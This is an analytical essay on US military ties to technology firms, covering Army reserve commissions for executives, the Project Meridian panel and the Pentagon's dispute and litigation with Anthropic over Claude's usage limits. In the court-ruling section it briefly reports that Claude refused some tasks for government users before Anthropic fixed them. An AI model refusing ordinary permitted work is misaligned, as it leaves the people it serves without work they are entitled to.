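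Detachment 201's officers have a less prominent role, but they too advise on matters that arise before any contract. The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers* lists defense industry investment and strategy for autonomous systems among the subjects of their brainstorming sessions. Conflict-of-interest rules focus on narrower decisions, so they may not cover such general advice.

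In *The Business of Military AI*, a study for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh and Ayoub (2026) accept the Army's statement that the officers will stay out of its contracts with companies. They warn that the officers' input could still lead the Army to use more technology from the officers' employers. The Brennan Center wants tighter controls on military AI, and this part of the study gives no example of such influence from the unit's first year.

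A better example of agenda-setting from Toh and Ayoub is the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 and Eric Schmidt chaired. In 2021 Congress wrote more than 100 of its recommendations into law with bipartisan support, so a panel led by a technology executive can shape a good deal of legislation. But Congress had set up the commission to advance American leadership in AI, and many members of Congress probably already wanted much of what it proposed. Counting the enacted recommendations isn't enough to show capture, because someone would have to identify those that helped AI companies at the public's expense.

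The study also describes a dispute over how the Pentagon checks prices. The Truth in Negotiations Act makes contractors certify their cost data when there is too little competition for officials to judge a price. Congress set the contract threshold at $100,000 in 1962 and had raised it to $10 million by 2025. Federal law now also exempts companies that do not usually sell to the military. Supporters of these changes say the paperwork drives newcomers away, while Toh and Ayoub think the data stop sole suppliers from overcharging. Either could be a sincere view of the public interest, which is why Kwak thinks cultural capture is so hard to detect. Whatever the motives of the people who wrote the looser rule, the newer technology companies gain from it.

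### Who accuses whom of what

Richard Painter, the chief White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, objects mainly to the financial conflicts of interest. He told NPR that Musk, like every other contractor, wants to sell things to the Pentagon, and that nobody should mistake Musk's proposals for neutral public service. Painter added that the Bush administration made its Defense Department appointees sell their defense stocks, and said the second Trump administration has more financial conflicts than any other he has seen.

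The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argues that filling Project Meridian with industry leaders will "further skew" national security policy toward corporate priorities, in a statement quoted in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s New Project Slammed as Brazen Self-Dealing*. The word "further" implies that companies were already distorting policy before Musk and Luckey arrived.

Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, expects the panel to recommend far more spending on AI weapons at the expense of domestic needs, according to Common Dreams' *Lawsuit Targets Secretive Musk-Led Pentagon Panel Over 'Enormous Potential Conflicts of Interest'*. Public Citizen and the Project On Government Oversight are among the groups suing over the panel's secrecy. If the panel's report does recommend this, it would be weak evidence of capture, because a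 panel of retired generals with no investments might also tell Hegseth to spend more on AI weapons.

The most formal complaint about Detachment 201 came on 1 July 2025, eighteen days after its first officers took the oath, when the Democracy Defenders Fund asked the Pentagon's inspector general, Steven Stebbins, to investigate the appointments. In a letter that MeriTalk quotes at length, the group said that putting the four executives in charge of the military's use of AI was "handing the henhouse keys over to the fox". It argued that they could use their positions or nonpublic information to benefit their outside employers, in violation of federal law. It also said that those employers had hundreds of millions of dollars at stake and that some of the officers might personally profit from large contracts.

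The letter identified a risk but did not allege a specific corrupt act, which is unsurprising because the officers had barely started. It also overstated their authority, since they advise on the Army's use of AI and do not run it. But the financial interest is real, since Sankar reportedly holds Palantir stock and options worth more than $200 million. When The Next Web covered the controversy almost a year later, it mentioned the request for an investigation but reported no outcome.

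MeriTalk calls the Democracy Defenders Fund a political action committee, while the House Oversight Committee's *Comer Continues to Investigate Violations of Political Lobbying Restrictions* (2026) describes it as a tax-exempt charity co-founded by Norm Eisen, a former ambassador. The committee's Republican chairman is investigating the group's political activity. The group's politics might explain why it chose this target, but they have no bearing on whether Sankar's shares create a conflict of interest.

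Some military critics object instead that the executives did not earn their rank. Shannon Szukala, a security analyst and Iraq war veteran quoted in El País, argues that the Army could have made them technical advisers, and that making them lieutenant colonels devalues the sacrifice and long commitment of career officers. This objection would apply equally to a professor with nothing to sell. The worry about company influence would remain even if the executives advised as civilians, as Musk and Luckey do.

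The two complaints overlap when rank gives executives access to commanders. Ángel Gómez de Ágreda, a Spanish air force colonel in the reserve, told El País that executives with junior ranks would have found it hard to talk directly and naturally with commanders. He also thinks the Army wanted to make its cooperation with these companies visible. If he is right about access, senior rank helps the executives get a hearing, but how they use it is a separate question.

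### Enthusiasm that came first

The timeline weakens the agenda-setting argument. The Pentagon began Project Maven, which uses AI to find targets in drone and satellite footage, in 2017. The Biden administration started Replicator, a program to build thousands of cheap drones. The idea for Detachment 201 dates from April 2023, according to El País, before Parmeter met Sankar. Hegseth had already ordered drones into every Army division.

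Project Meridian's announcement raises the same difficulty. *Project Meridian* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare that day. A four-star officer will lead the command and expand the use of AI-directed and robotic systems across the military, according to Mint's *How Trump Plans To Use Elon Musk At Pentagon For Future Wars*. Hegseth had therefore chosen a direction that suits Anduril before its founder gave any advice on the panel.

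Critics can reply that even if the enthusiasm predates these advisers, it may not predate the industry's influence. Google and Palantir worked on Maven at the start, and the Defense Innovation Board, on which Schmidt had a seat, was created a year before Maven. Toh and Ayoub think technology companies have spent years promoting AI as decisive in war and themselves as its best suppliers. On this account, Hegseth did not need Musk and Luckey to persuade him because others in the industry had already done so.

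This is a reasonable reply, but it makes the posts less important. If companies shaped the Pentagon's outlook through a decade of contracts, conferences and lobbying, then closing Detachment 201 and Project Meridian would change little. A stronger argument for the critics is that advisers affect the details of a policy whose direction is settled. A supplier could gain or lose a great deal depending on whether the Pentagon buys ten thousand drones or a hundred thousand, and whether it waits for thorough tests.

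Advisers also cannot spend money. Another former Pentagon official told NPR that making recommendations, which Congress can accept or reject, is very different from writing a requirement for a system and then bidding on it. The military services have their own plans for future wars, and their officials may resist a report that Musk and Luckey helped write. A senior official at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, wondered why the Pentagon needed another panel when many people were already studying the subject.

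The older defense contractors will also resist. Stigler's theory works best when an organized industry faces a scattered public, but here the newcomers face well-organized rivals. Lockheed Martin and RTX each spent more than $10 million on lobbying in 2025, against $4.4 million for Palantir and $1.7 million for Anduril. The older firms have also spread their factories across many congressional districts. General Dynamics, which makes the Army's main tank, is likely to oppose replacing that tank with drones.

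But that rivalry might not protect taxpayers. The railroads and truckers in Stigler's study competed for the same freight, so one's gain was often the other's loss. Congress, however, can enlarge the defense budget and buy both the drones and the tanks. Both groups of companies would then get what they wanted, and the public would pay for a force that nobody would have designed from scratch.

The public interest is also hard to determine here. The war in Ukraine persuaded many American officials that drones matter. Yet drones that American start-ups sent there proved error-prone, difficult to repair and easy to jam, according to Toh and Ayoub. A heavy bet on drones could be wise preparation or an expensive mistake. Writing about the banks, Kwak warns that a bad result does not prove a policy was unreasonable when officials chose it.

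Investigators can partly apply Carpenter and Moss's standard to Project Meridian by comparing the panel's final report with the services' existing plans, which show what the military thought it needed before the panel met. If the report recommends many more drones and satellites than those plans include, investigators would need to know who proposed the increase and what evidence MITRE had for it. The public may not learn all of this, since Hegseth plans to keep some of the report classified.

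## The case that the posts are expert service, and the case that both sides gain

The Army rejects both the control and the capture accounts. Its officials say that the technology industry has skills soldiers lack, that the officers advise but make no purchases, and that the military has recruited this way before. Some economists also reject the choice between the two, because they think the military and the largest technology companies have come to depend on each other at everyone else's expense.

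### The Army's explanation

"We desperately need what they are good at," Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll said of the first four executives, as quoted in San Jose Inside's *The Militarization of Silicon Valley*. Some outside researchers also see a need. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that the Pentagon has little ability to use the strongest models for many of its most important needs, and recommends closer partnerships with AI companies. But it attributes the problem mainly to a lack of computing infrastructure and to slow policy and purchasing. A part-time adviser can't supply data centers, but one who has built them may know which rules make them harder to build.

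Dave Butler, spokesman for the Army's chief of staff, said there was "plenty of precedent" for the commissions, according to Breaking Defense's *Palantir, Meta, OpenAI execs to commission into Army reserve, form ‘Detachment 201’* (2025). He said the Army used to bring in top talent during wars and now does so beforehand, to prepare for and deter them.

The everyday precedent is the reserve doctor or lawyer, whom the Army commissions directly, usually as a captain or major, and who can start work in their own field at once, as Task & Purpose's *Army bringing in big tech executives as lieutenant colonels* explains. The Marines and some states also recruit civilians with cybersecurity skills, according to OODA Loop's *Wanted*. The closest wartime match is probably William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors, whom the Army made a lieutenant general in 1942. But he had left the company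 in 1940 to help organize military production. Reserve doctors keep their civilian jobs, but their hospitals rarely compete for Army contracts. The precedents are therefore weakest on critics' main worry, that the executives still work for companies that sell to the military.

A reserve doctor also joins to do a job that already exists. In June 2025, after the four had taken the oath, Army spokesman Steve Warren told reporters that the Army had not yet chosen their projects and would first teach them "which hand to salute with", according to Defense One's *The Army’s not sure what its new ‘Executive Innovation Corps’ will actually do* (2025). Butler had mentioned talent management, meaning how to recruit and train technical people, but no specific task. Officials had had time to choose one, because the defense secretary's office had proposed the idea to the services about 18 months earlier.

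An organization that knows which skill it lacks normally defines the job before looking for someone to fill it. Military.com's *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) describes the Army as recruiting the talent first and then creating jobs around it. This approach is defensible in a pilot program meant partly to attract other technologists, but it weakens the claim that the Army commissioned these four to fill a known gap.

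By January 2026 the Army could give examples of the officers' work. Alex Miller, its chief technology officer, said they had helped place software developers in operational units, trace the supply chains of critical munitions so that factories could make them faster, and adapt self-driving car technology for flying and seagoing robots (DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026)). The Army later said their work had also influenced investments in its "Organic Industrial Base", the Army's own depots, arsenals and ammunition plants.

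These sound like useful projects. But the Army gave few details and has an interest in praising a program it is expanding, so outsiders can't tell whether the advice changed anything.

Miller also said that the Army had put "very tight guardrails" on the officers. Palantir's Shyam Sankar could not work on AI programs as a reservist, but had been "very helpful" on talent management. These limits reduce concern about conflicts of interest, but they also weaken the argument that the posts bring in rare expertise. Many executives with no defense contracts know how to hire engineers. Sankar's rarest knowledge is about selling and deploying AI software in large bureaucracies, and the Army can't use much of it without getting close to Palantir's business.

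### What the uniform adds

The Pentagon could already get outside advice by hiring consultants or appointing civilians to panels. When DefenseScoop asked Miller why the executives could not serve as civilians, he said they wanted to serve in uniform and had the talent for a senior rank. He added that units respond differently to someone who wears the uniform, shares the hardship and could be sent to war.

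This argument is convincing for an officer who spends time with soldiers, and Miller said that the executives had embedded with units. A sergeant may tell a fellow soldier that a piece of equipment is useless but be polite about it to a visiting consultant. The argument is less convincing for meetings with generals, who are used to hearing from civilians. Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey are helping to lead Project Meridian without commissions.

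The reserve is also cheap. Military.com estimates that a new part-time lieutenant colonel earns roughly $10,000 a year, which would buy very little of these executives' time at commercial rates. It also expects the posts to bring the executives more contacts inside the Pentagon and constant direct access to senior Army leaders, which a consulting contract might not provide. The Army gets good advice at a low price partly because the executives value that access.

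Warren played down the executives' rank, saying "they're lieutenant colonels" and not senior decision-makers. Military.com notes that this is often the minimum rank needed to get into meetings at the Pentagon. The Army could legally have commissioned them one rank higher, as colonels, but only with Senate confirmation.

Almost all of the nearly two dozen people Military.com interviewed, including officers, analysts and congressional aides, criticized how the Army had introduced the program but strongly supported bringing skilled civilians into uniform. Katherine Kuzminski of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said that a war in the Pacific would require more such people, and suggested looking to UPS and FedEx for logistics expertise. That would make the program much more like the reserve doctors and less like an exclusive arrangement for AI companies.

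### Why the executives say they joined

The executives mostly give patriotic reasons for serving. On the day he took the oath, Sankar (2025) published an essay in The Free Press about his father, who grew up in a mud hut in India. He wrote that America had given them both a life and that technologists like him now needed to give back. He promised to donate his Army pay to a charity for soldiers and their families. He had sold $367.9 million of Palantir stock the year before, so the pay would not have been a motive.

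Meta's Andrew Bosworth wrote that he had accepted the commission "in a personal capacity" because he wanted to help advance American technology. Days earlier he had defended Meta's defense work in similar terms, saying that Silicon Valley has a stronger "patriotic underpinning" than people think and that a "silent majority" there had long wanted to work on defense (Slashdot's *Meta's Push Into Defense Tech Reflects Cultural Shift, CTO Says*). Because he gave both explanations in the same month, his personal reasons are hard to separate from the company's.

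Sam Pullara and Serkan Piantino were among the officers commissioned in 2026. Pullara mentioned his father's military service, and Piantino said that people with relevant experience have a duty to offer it.

Sheera Frenkel, a New York Times reporter, describes a wider mix of motives among technology executives in KQED's *‘We Have To, and Are Proud To’* (2025). The war in Ukraine convinced many of them that the US Army was unready for modern war. Some think President Trump is good for business. Senior people at Meta and Google told Frenkel they were jealous of Palantir's government contracts and wished they had started sooner. Meta had struggled to interest the public in virtual reality, and the military was a customer that might spend half a billion dollars on headsets.

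There is no reason to doubt that Sankar and Bosworth mean what they say, but their sincerity is weak evidence about the effect of the posts. If Kwak is right about cultural capture, a patriot who believes that the Army needs more AI will be more persuasive to generals than a salesperson.

### Recommending and buying

Warren's main defense of the program was that the officers are "not making acquisition decisions". Butler similarly expected them to work on broad subjects and stay away from major purchases. The former Pentagon official who spoke to NPR made the same argument about Project Meridian, saying that recommending differs from writing a requirement and then bidding on it. This argument deserves more weight than critics usually give it.

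Before an adviser's recommendation becomes a sale, officials have to accept it and turn it into a requirement, Congress has to fund it, and other officials have to invite bids and choose a winner. People with no stake in the adviser's company can stop it at any of these points. An adviser who writes the requirement and then bids on it avoids the most important of these checks.

The Pentagon says there is another check on Project Meridian. It told NPR that the nonprofit MITRE is responsible for both the analysis and the recommendations, and that the study looks 10 to 20 years ahead. Luckey and Musk can't be sure which companies will be selling the best drones or satellites by then. But Hegseth's memo also asked for weapons that the Pentagon could start developing and fielding, which would give a head start to companies that already make something similar.

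The distinction is a good answer to the charge that advisers will steer contracts to their employers, but a weaker one to the worry that they will enlarge the market in which those employers sell. The Week's *Army commissions tech execs as officer recruits* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Detachment 201's officers would advise the Army on "acquiring more commercial technology", which Palantir and Meta both sell.

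How much the distinction between advising and deciding protects against depends on how often officials reject the advice. If the Army rejected a third of what Detachment 201 proposed, the officers would clearly be only advisers. If it adopted nearly everything, the distinction would be mostly formal. The Army has described the advice only in general terms, so outsiders cannot work out how often it is rejected. A senior official at the Government Accountability Office made a similar point to NPR about Project Meridian. The official said advisers are supposed to sign safeguards that keep them away from purchasing, but people should still pay attention to what the study produces.

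### When each side needs the other

The Army's defense depends on a clear line between the public institution that asks for advice and the private people who give it. Scholars of the military-industrial complex doubt that such a line exists. The term "military-industrial complex" comes from President Eisenhower's 1961 farewell address, in which he warned about the combined influence of the armed forces and the arms industry.

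*Blurring Boundaries* (Coveri, Cozza and Guarascio, 2024) gives the fullest statement of this view for technology companies, working in a tradition that runs from Marx through early theories of imperialism. It traces the mutual dependence of the US military and the big digital platforms to three sources. The companies grew out of military research. They now control infrastructure and technology that the armed forces need, such as cloud computing and AI. They also serve as the government's "eyes and ears" at home and abroad, because they hold so much data and the tools to search it.

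Executives tell much the same history as the Marxist economists. Bosworth has said that the military, academics and private industry founded Silicon Valley together. Unlike the economists, he welcomes its renewed defense work, which he calls a "return to grace" (Hargreaves Lansdown's *Meta's tech chief says it's time for Silicon Valley*).

In slides from February 2026, Guarascio argues that the state now can't do without the companies' infrastructure, technology and know-how, while the companies need the state to protect their hold on markets, prevent hostile regulation and supply public money.

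The money is probably the least important of these for the largest companies. Lockheed Martin depends mainly on government orders, but Google and Meta earn most of their profits from civilians and could do without the Pentagon as a customer. Protection matters more to them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) shows how AI companies cite national security when they ask for it. OpenAI told the federal government that state AI laws could undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. A company that the Pentagon relies on can make this request with more confidence.

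The dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use showed that the state also depends on the labs. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that the dispute showed a privately run model can become so important that people treat its safety limits as limits on the state. The Pentagon would have had little reason to worry about the terms of service of a product it could easily replace.

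In this account both sides lose some freedom. A lab that depends on the Pentagon for business and political protection will find it hard to refuse a request. Officials whose systems depend on a lab's model will hesitate to punish the lab or support rules that might slow it down. Guarascio and Reljic conclude that the relationship strengthens the companies economically and weakens the state's capacity.

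The public loses because both parties would rather settle their differences privately. Normally a regulator might expose a company's failings, or a company might object publicly to how the military uses its product. If each needs the other, both have a reason to keep quiet, and Congress hears less from either. Employees used to be another source of information. More than 3,000 Google workers signed a letter against Project Maven in 2018, and the company backed down. Frenkel found that engineers at such companies still worry about military work but rarely say so publicly, mostly because they fear losing their jobs after years of layoffs.

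Advisory posts could make this worse by moving more of the conversation into closed meetings. But the academic case doesn't depend on them. Coveri and colleagues published nine months before the first executives took the oath, and their evidence is contracts, job moves and the companies' part in wars such as the one in Ukraine. They also study the large platforms, so their findings may not all apply to OpenAI or Anthropic.

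### How to recognize mutual dependence

The theory of mutual dependence is hard to test because it can explain almost any result. Whether the government or the company gets its way, the outcome can be attributed to that side's power. To be useful, the theory has to predict something that the control and capture theories don't.

A serious quarrel would best show how the government and the labs are related. Suppose the Pentagon demands that a lab drop a safety limit and the lab refuses. If the government controls the lab, the lab soon gives in and the government loses little by insisting. If the company has captured the Pentagon, officials drop the demand, even though they could have bought something equally good elsewhere. If each depends on the other, a break hurts both, so they are likely to threaten each other, compromise and resume business without admitting much. In an ordinary market,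 they would find other partners.

The Anthropic dispute gives clearer evidence that the government depended on the company than that the company depended on the government. Within months of the president's order to stop using Anthropic's technology, the National Security Agency was reportedly using its best model. Anthropic, however, gave up military business rather than change its terms. The temporary restriction on its Fable 5 model showed that Washington could hurt the company, but governments can also hurt companies they don't need, so the restriction doesn't show mutual dependence.

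A second sign is how easily the Pentagon could switch labs. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* proposes designing military systems so that officials can replace one company's model with another's. If a switch took a few weeks, the Pentagon would no longer depend on any single lab, though it would still depend on the few companies that make the best models. If it took years, a lab's refusal would matter far more, whoever sat on the advisory panels.

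Capture and mutual dependence also differ in who is harmed. Capture should leave the Pentagon worse off, with weapons it would not otherwise have chosen. Under mutual dependence, the Pentagon may get exactly what it wants while people outside the arrangement are harmed. The clearest evidence of this would be defense officials lobbying against consumer protection or safety rules on a company's behalf because they rely on its model. An executive in uniform could help arrange that, but so could an ordinary lobbyist.

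## What power over a company the government gets by giving its executive a post

A reserve commission gives the Army authority over the person who accepts it. Commanders can give the officer orders, the Army can court-martial an officer who disobeys, and the government can sometimes make the officer serve full time. This authority may not extend to the officer's company, because a company's products depend on its chief executive, board and contracts.

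### Military authority over a reservist

A reserve officer is subject to the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the armed forces, while on active duty and during scheduled training, and is in most respects a civilian for the rest of the year. An officer who serves only the fourteen days a year that Detachment 201 requires is outside the code for about 350 days. The Army can recall an officer to stand trial for an offense committed on duty, but it can't court-martial one for a decision made at the company between periods of duty.

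Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, which contains the military's trial rules, even an order given during training must relate to military duty, and it can't interfere with a person's private affairs without a valid military purpose. If a general ordered Andrew Bosworth to remove a restriction from the license for Meta's AI models, Bosworth would have a strong argument that the order was unlawful. If he obeyed anyway, he would be acting as Meta's chief technology officer, with a duty to act in the interest of Meta's shareholders, and Mark Zuckerberg could immediately overrule him.

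The government's harshest power over these officers is to put them on active duty without their consent. Title 10 of the US Code, which contains most of the law on the armed forces, allows this on several grounds.

| Section of Title 10 | When the government can use it | Longest call-up |
|---|---|---|
| 12301(a) | War or a national emergency declared by Congress | The war or emergency plus six months |
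| 12302 | A national emergency declared by the president | 24 months in a row |
| 12304 | A named military operation, with no emergency | 365 days in a row |
| 12301(b) | Any time | 15 days a year |

Detachment 201's officers belong to the Selected Reserve, the part of the reserve that the government usually calls on first, so all four provisions apply to them. The president's emergency power is also easier to use than it sounds, because presidents have repeatedly renewed the emergency declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the Pentagon has relied on it for call-ups.

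A call-up would give the Army a skilled technologist for a year or two, and commanders could order that person to design systems for soldiers. The company would still own its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. It would mainly lose a senior manager, and it would normally have to give that person the job back afterward. The government could threaten a call-up to put pressure on a lab, but only a lab that couldn't manage without one executive would have much to fear. Such a threat would also put off other executives the Army hoped to recruit.

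Leaving the Army Reserve is harder than joining it. Under Army rules, an officer's resignation takes effect only if the Army accepts it, and the Army can refuse if the officer still owes service. An officer who wants to do less can ask to move to the Individual Ready Reserve, whose members don't train regularly but can still be called up. The president can discharge a reserve officer at will, but a technology executive would have little reason to fear losing the Army's modest part-time pay.

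The obligation also stays with the person when they change jobs, so OpenAI no longer had a commissioned officer on its staff once Kevin Weil left to start a drug company. Any control the government had over OpenAI through his commission would have ended then.

An advisory seat gives the government even less authority than this. Members of the Science, Technology and Innovation Board and the leaders of Project Meridian aren't bound by their posts to follow military orders, can't be court-martialed for ignoring a request, and can leave when they like. The Pentagon can do little more than decline to renew an appointment. Elon Musk, the only post holder who heads a frontier lab, has given the government almost no authority over him by taking his post.

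### Powers over the company itself

The government has much better tools for getting what it wants from a lab than giving one of its executives a post. The usual one is the contract, because the Pentagon can set terms that a company must either accept or lose the business. For example, Hegseth's January 2026 strategy requires AI contracts to include an "any lawful use" clause, under which a lab can't forbid a military use that the law permits.

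If the Pentagon stops using a lab's model, its contractors can still use that model in their military work. A supply chain risk designation lets the Pentagon keep the model out of that work too. The lab can then lose much more than its Pentagon contract was worth, because software companies, consultants and weapons makers that serve the military may all switch to another model.

The Defense Production Act, on which President Biden based the reporting rules, also lets the president compel a company to accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. Deliberate refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. President Trump invoked the act in March 2020 to make General Motors produce ventilators. Most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them.

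How the act would apply to an AI model is unclear. An order for a model that a lab already sells is much like an order for ventilators. An order to supply it without usage limits is harder to justify, because the Commerce Department's rules under the act let a supplier reject a customer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. An order to retrain a model without its safeguards would be even harder to justify, because the lab would have to make something it doesn't sell. Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic in February 2026 but then moved to exclude the company instead, so the courts did not have to settle these questions.

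### Anthropic's refusal

Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts of that quarrel in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon treated Anthropic as a trusted supplier until early 2026. US intelligence and defense agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and the Pentagon's security agency had cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

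The terms for military users were looser than those for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, for example, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon typed into Claude.

In fall 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, and the Pentagon asked for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses for three months with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also thought AI had enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen, so a promise to obey existing law would not protect Americans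 from them. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, Hegseth said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that Hegseth was treating Anthropic as a danger to national security in the first threat and as essential in the second.

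Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline had passed, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business at all with Anthropic. Within hours the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, and the US military used Anthropic's tools in the campaign, according to Duffy's *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*.

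Afterward, Michael wrote a four-page memo on the risk, dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed formal determinations under two laws the next day. On 4 March, with the designation complete, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal.

The damage quickly spread beyond the Pentagon. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to another model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the measures together could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The contract Hegseth had threatened to take away was worth at most $100 million a year, so the possible loss of other customers put more pressure on the company.

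That pressure didn't produce the clause Hegseth wanted, and nine months after the ultimatum the two bans were still in place. Anthropic had made its largest known concession, giving up most of its restrictions, during ordinary bargaining before anyone threatened it. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic had gone public the day before at a value of almost $2 trillion.

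Michael also complained in that interview that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. That is broader than the dispute in the court record, where the company refused only two uses. Either the disagreement had widened by November or Michael was describing the bans loosely.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws with different routes of appeal. Congress wrote both with foreign threats in mind. Duffy found no earlier public designation under the first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, and only one public use of the second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That was in 2025, when the government restricted Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with Russian ties, from intelligence contracts.

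| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 (the 2018 act) |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
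| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026, by 2 votes to 1 |

Lin blocked the government's measures with a preliminary injunction in March and ruled on the case in August. She found that section 3252 concerns covert acts such as hacking, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on its contract terms. Anthropic couldn't alter or shut down a model it had delivered, and the Pentagon tested each new one before using it. The government first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, then dropped that argument and said the company might secretly corrupt a future version, but Lin saw no evidence for that either.

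The procedure was also faulty. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with the company. Hegseth had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters mentioned none. The government conceded that no law allowed him to forbid military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

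Lin also ruled that the government had violated the Constitution by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism and by acting without first giving the company a chance to respond. She relied partly on the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance," and Michael's memo had cited its hostility in the press. Her ruling protects a lab from retaliation, but it does not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. She did not accept all of the company's claims, finding, for instance, that it had not shown that Trump's order exceeded his powers as president.

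The appeals court judged the second designation on the broader wording of the 2018 act. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao that the Pentagon had acted within the law. The two judges decided that training Claude to decline certain tasks counts as "manipulating" the product under the act, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. They accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes them. They also found that Hegseth had excluded the company over the contract, not its opinions on AI policy.

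Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defense system running on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed. This argument is more serious than the claim that Anthropic might become a saboteur, because a lab decides how a model behaves when training it, and a customer can't inspect that behavior as easily as it can read a contract. But the evidence that Claude's behavior had caused trouble was thin. The majority cited tasks that Claude had refused to perform for government users, but *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, points out that Anthropic had later fixed those problems. In one incident that Lin examined, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model.

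Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress passed the act to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product is a different case. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor would now have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

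Her warning matters for every lab that sells to the Pentagon. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics contractor would now count as a supply chain risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without protection, and whether a cloud company would if it threatened to cut off a government customer over unpaid bills. Under the majority's reading, it is hard to see why they would not, at least if the product is information technology and the supplier can change how it works.

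The ruling covers only Pentagon systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon, so other agencies can use Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. If the court reverses this ruling too, the government would lose its strongest tool against a lab that refuses its terms, at least for disputes like this one.

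### What the rival labs accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, covering classified networks, shortly after Hegseth cut off Anthropic. OpenAI said it had secured limits on mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI repeated these limits in July, when it published its principles for national security work.

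On paper, OpenAI got more than Anthropic had asked for, even though Hegseth was insisting on unrestricted access. The difference may lie in who decides doubtful cases. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. Duffy notes that OpenAI can enforce its limits only by ending the contract, which Anthropic also thought it was free to do. In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor hours after losing the Pentagon's business, but the doubt about enforcement is reasonable, because a supplier that walks away could now face the same designation.

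The January instruction applied to every contract for AI services, so it also covered SpaceX's AI arm and Google. Neither is known to have refused. Hegseth's remark that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns suggests that the rest of the industry was easier to deal with, although Lin does not name those vendors in describing the meeting.

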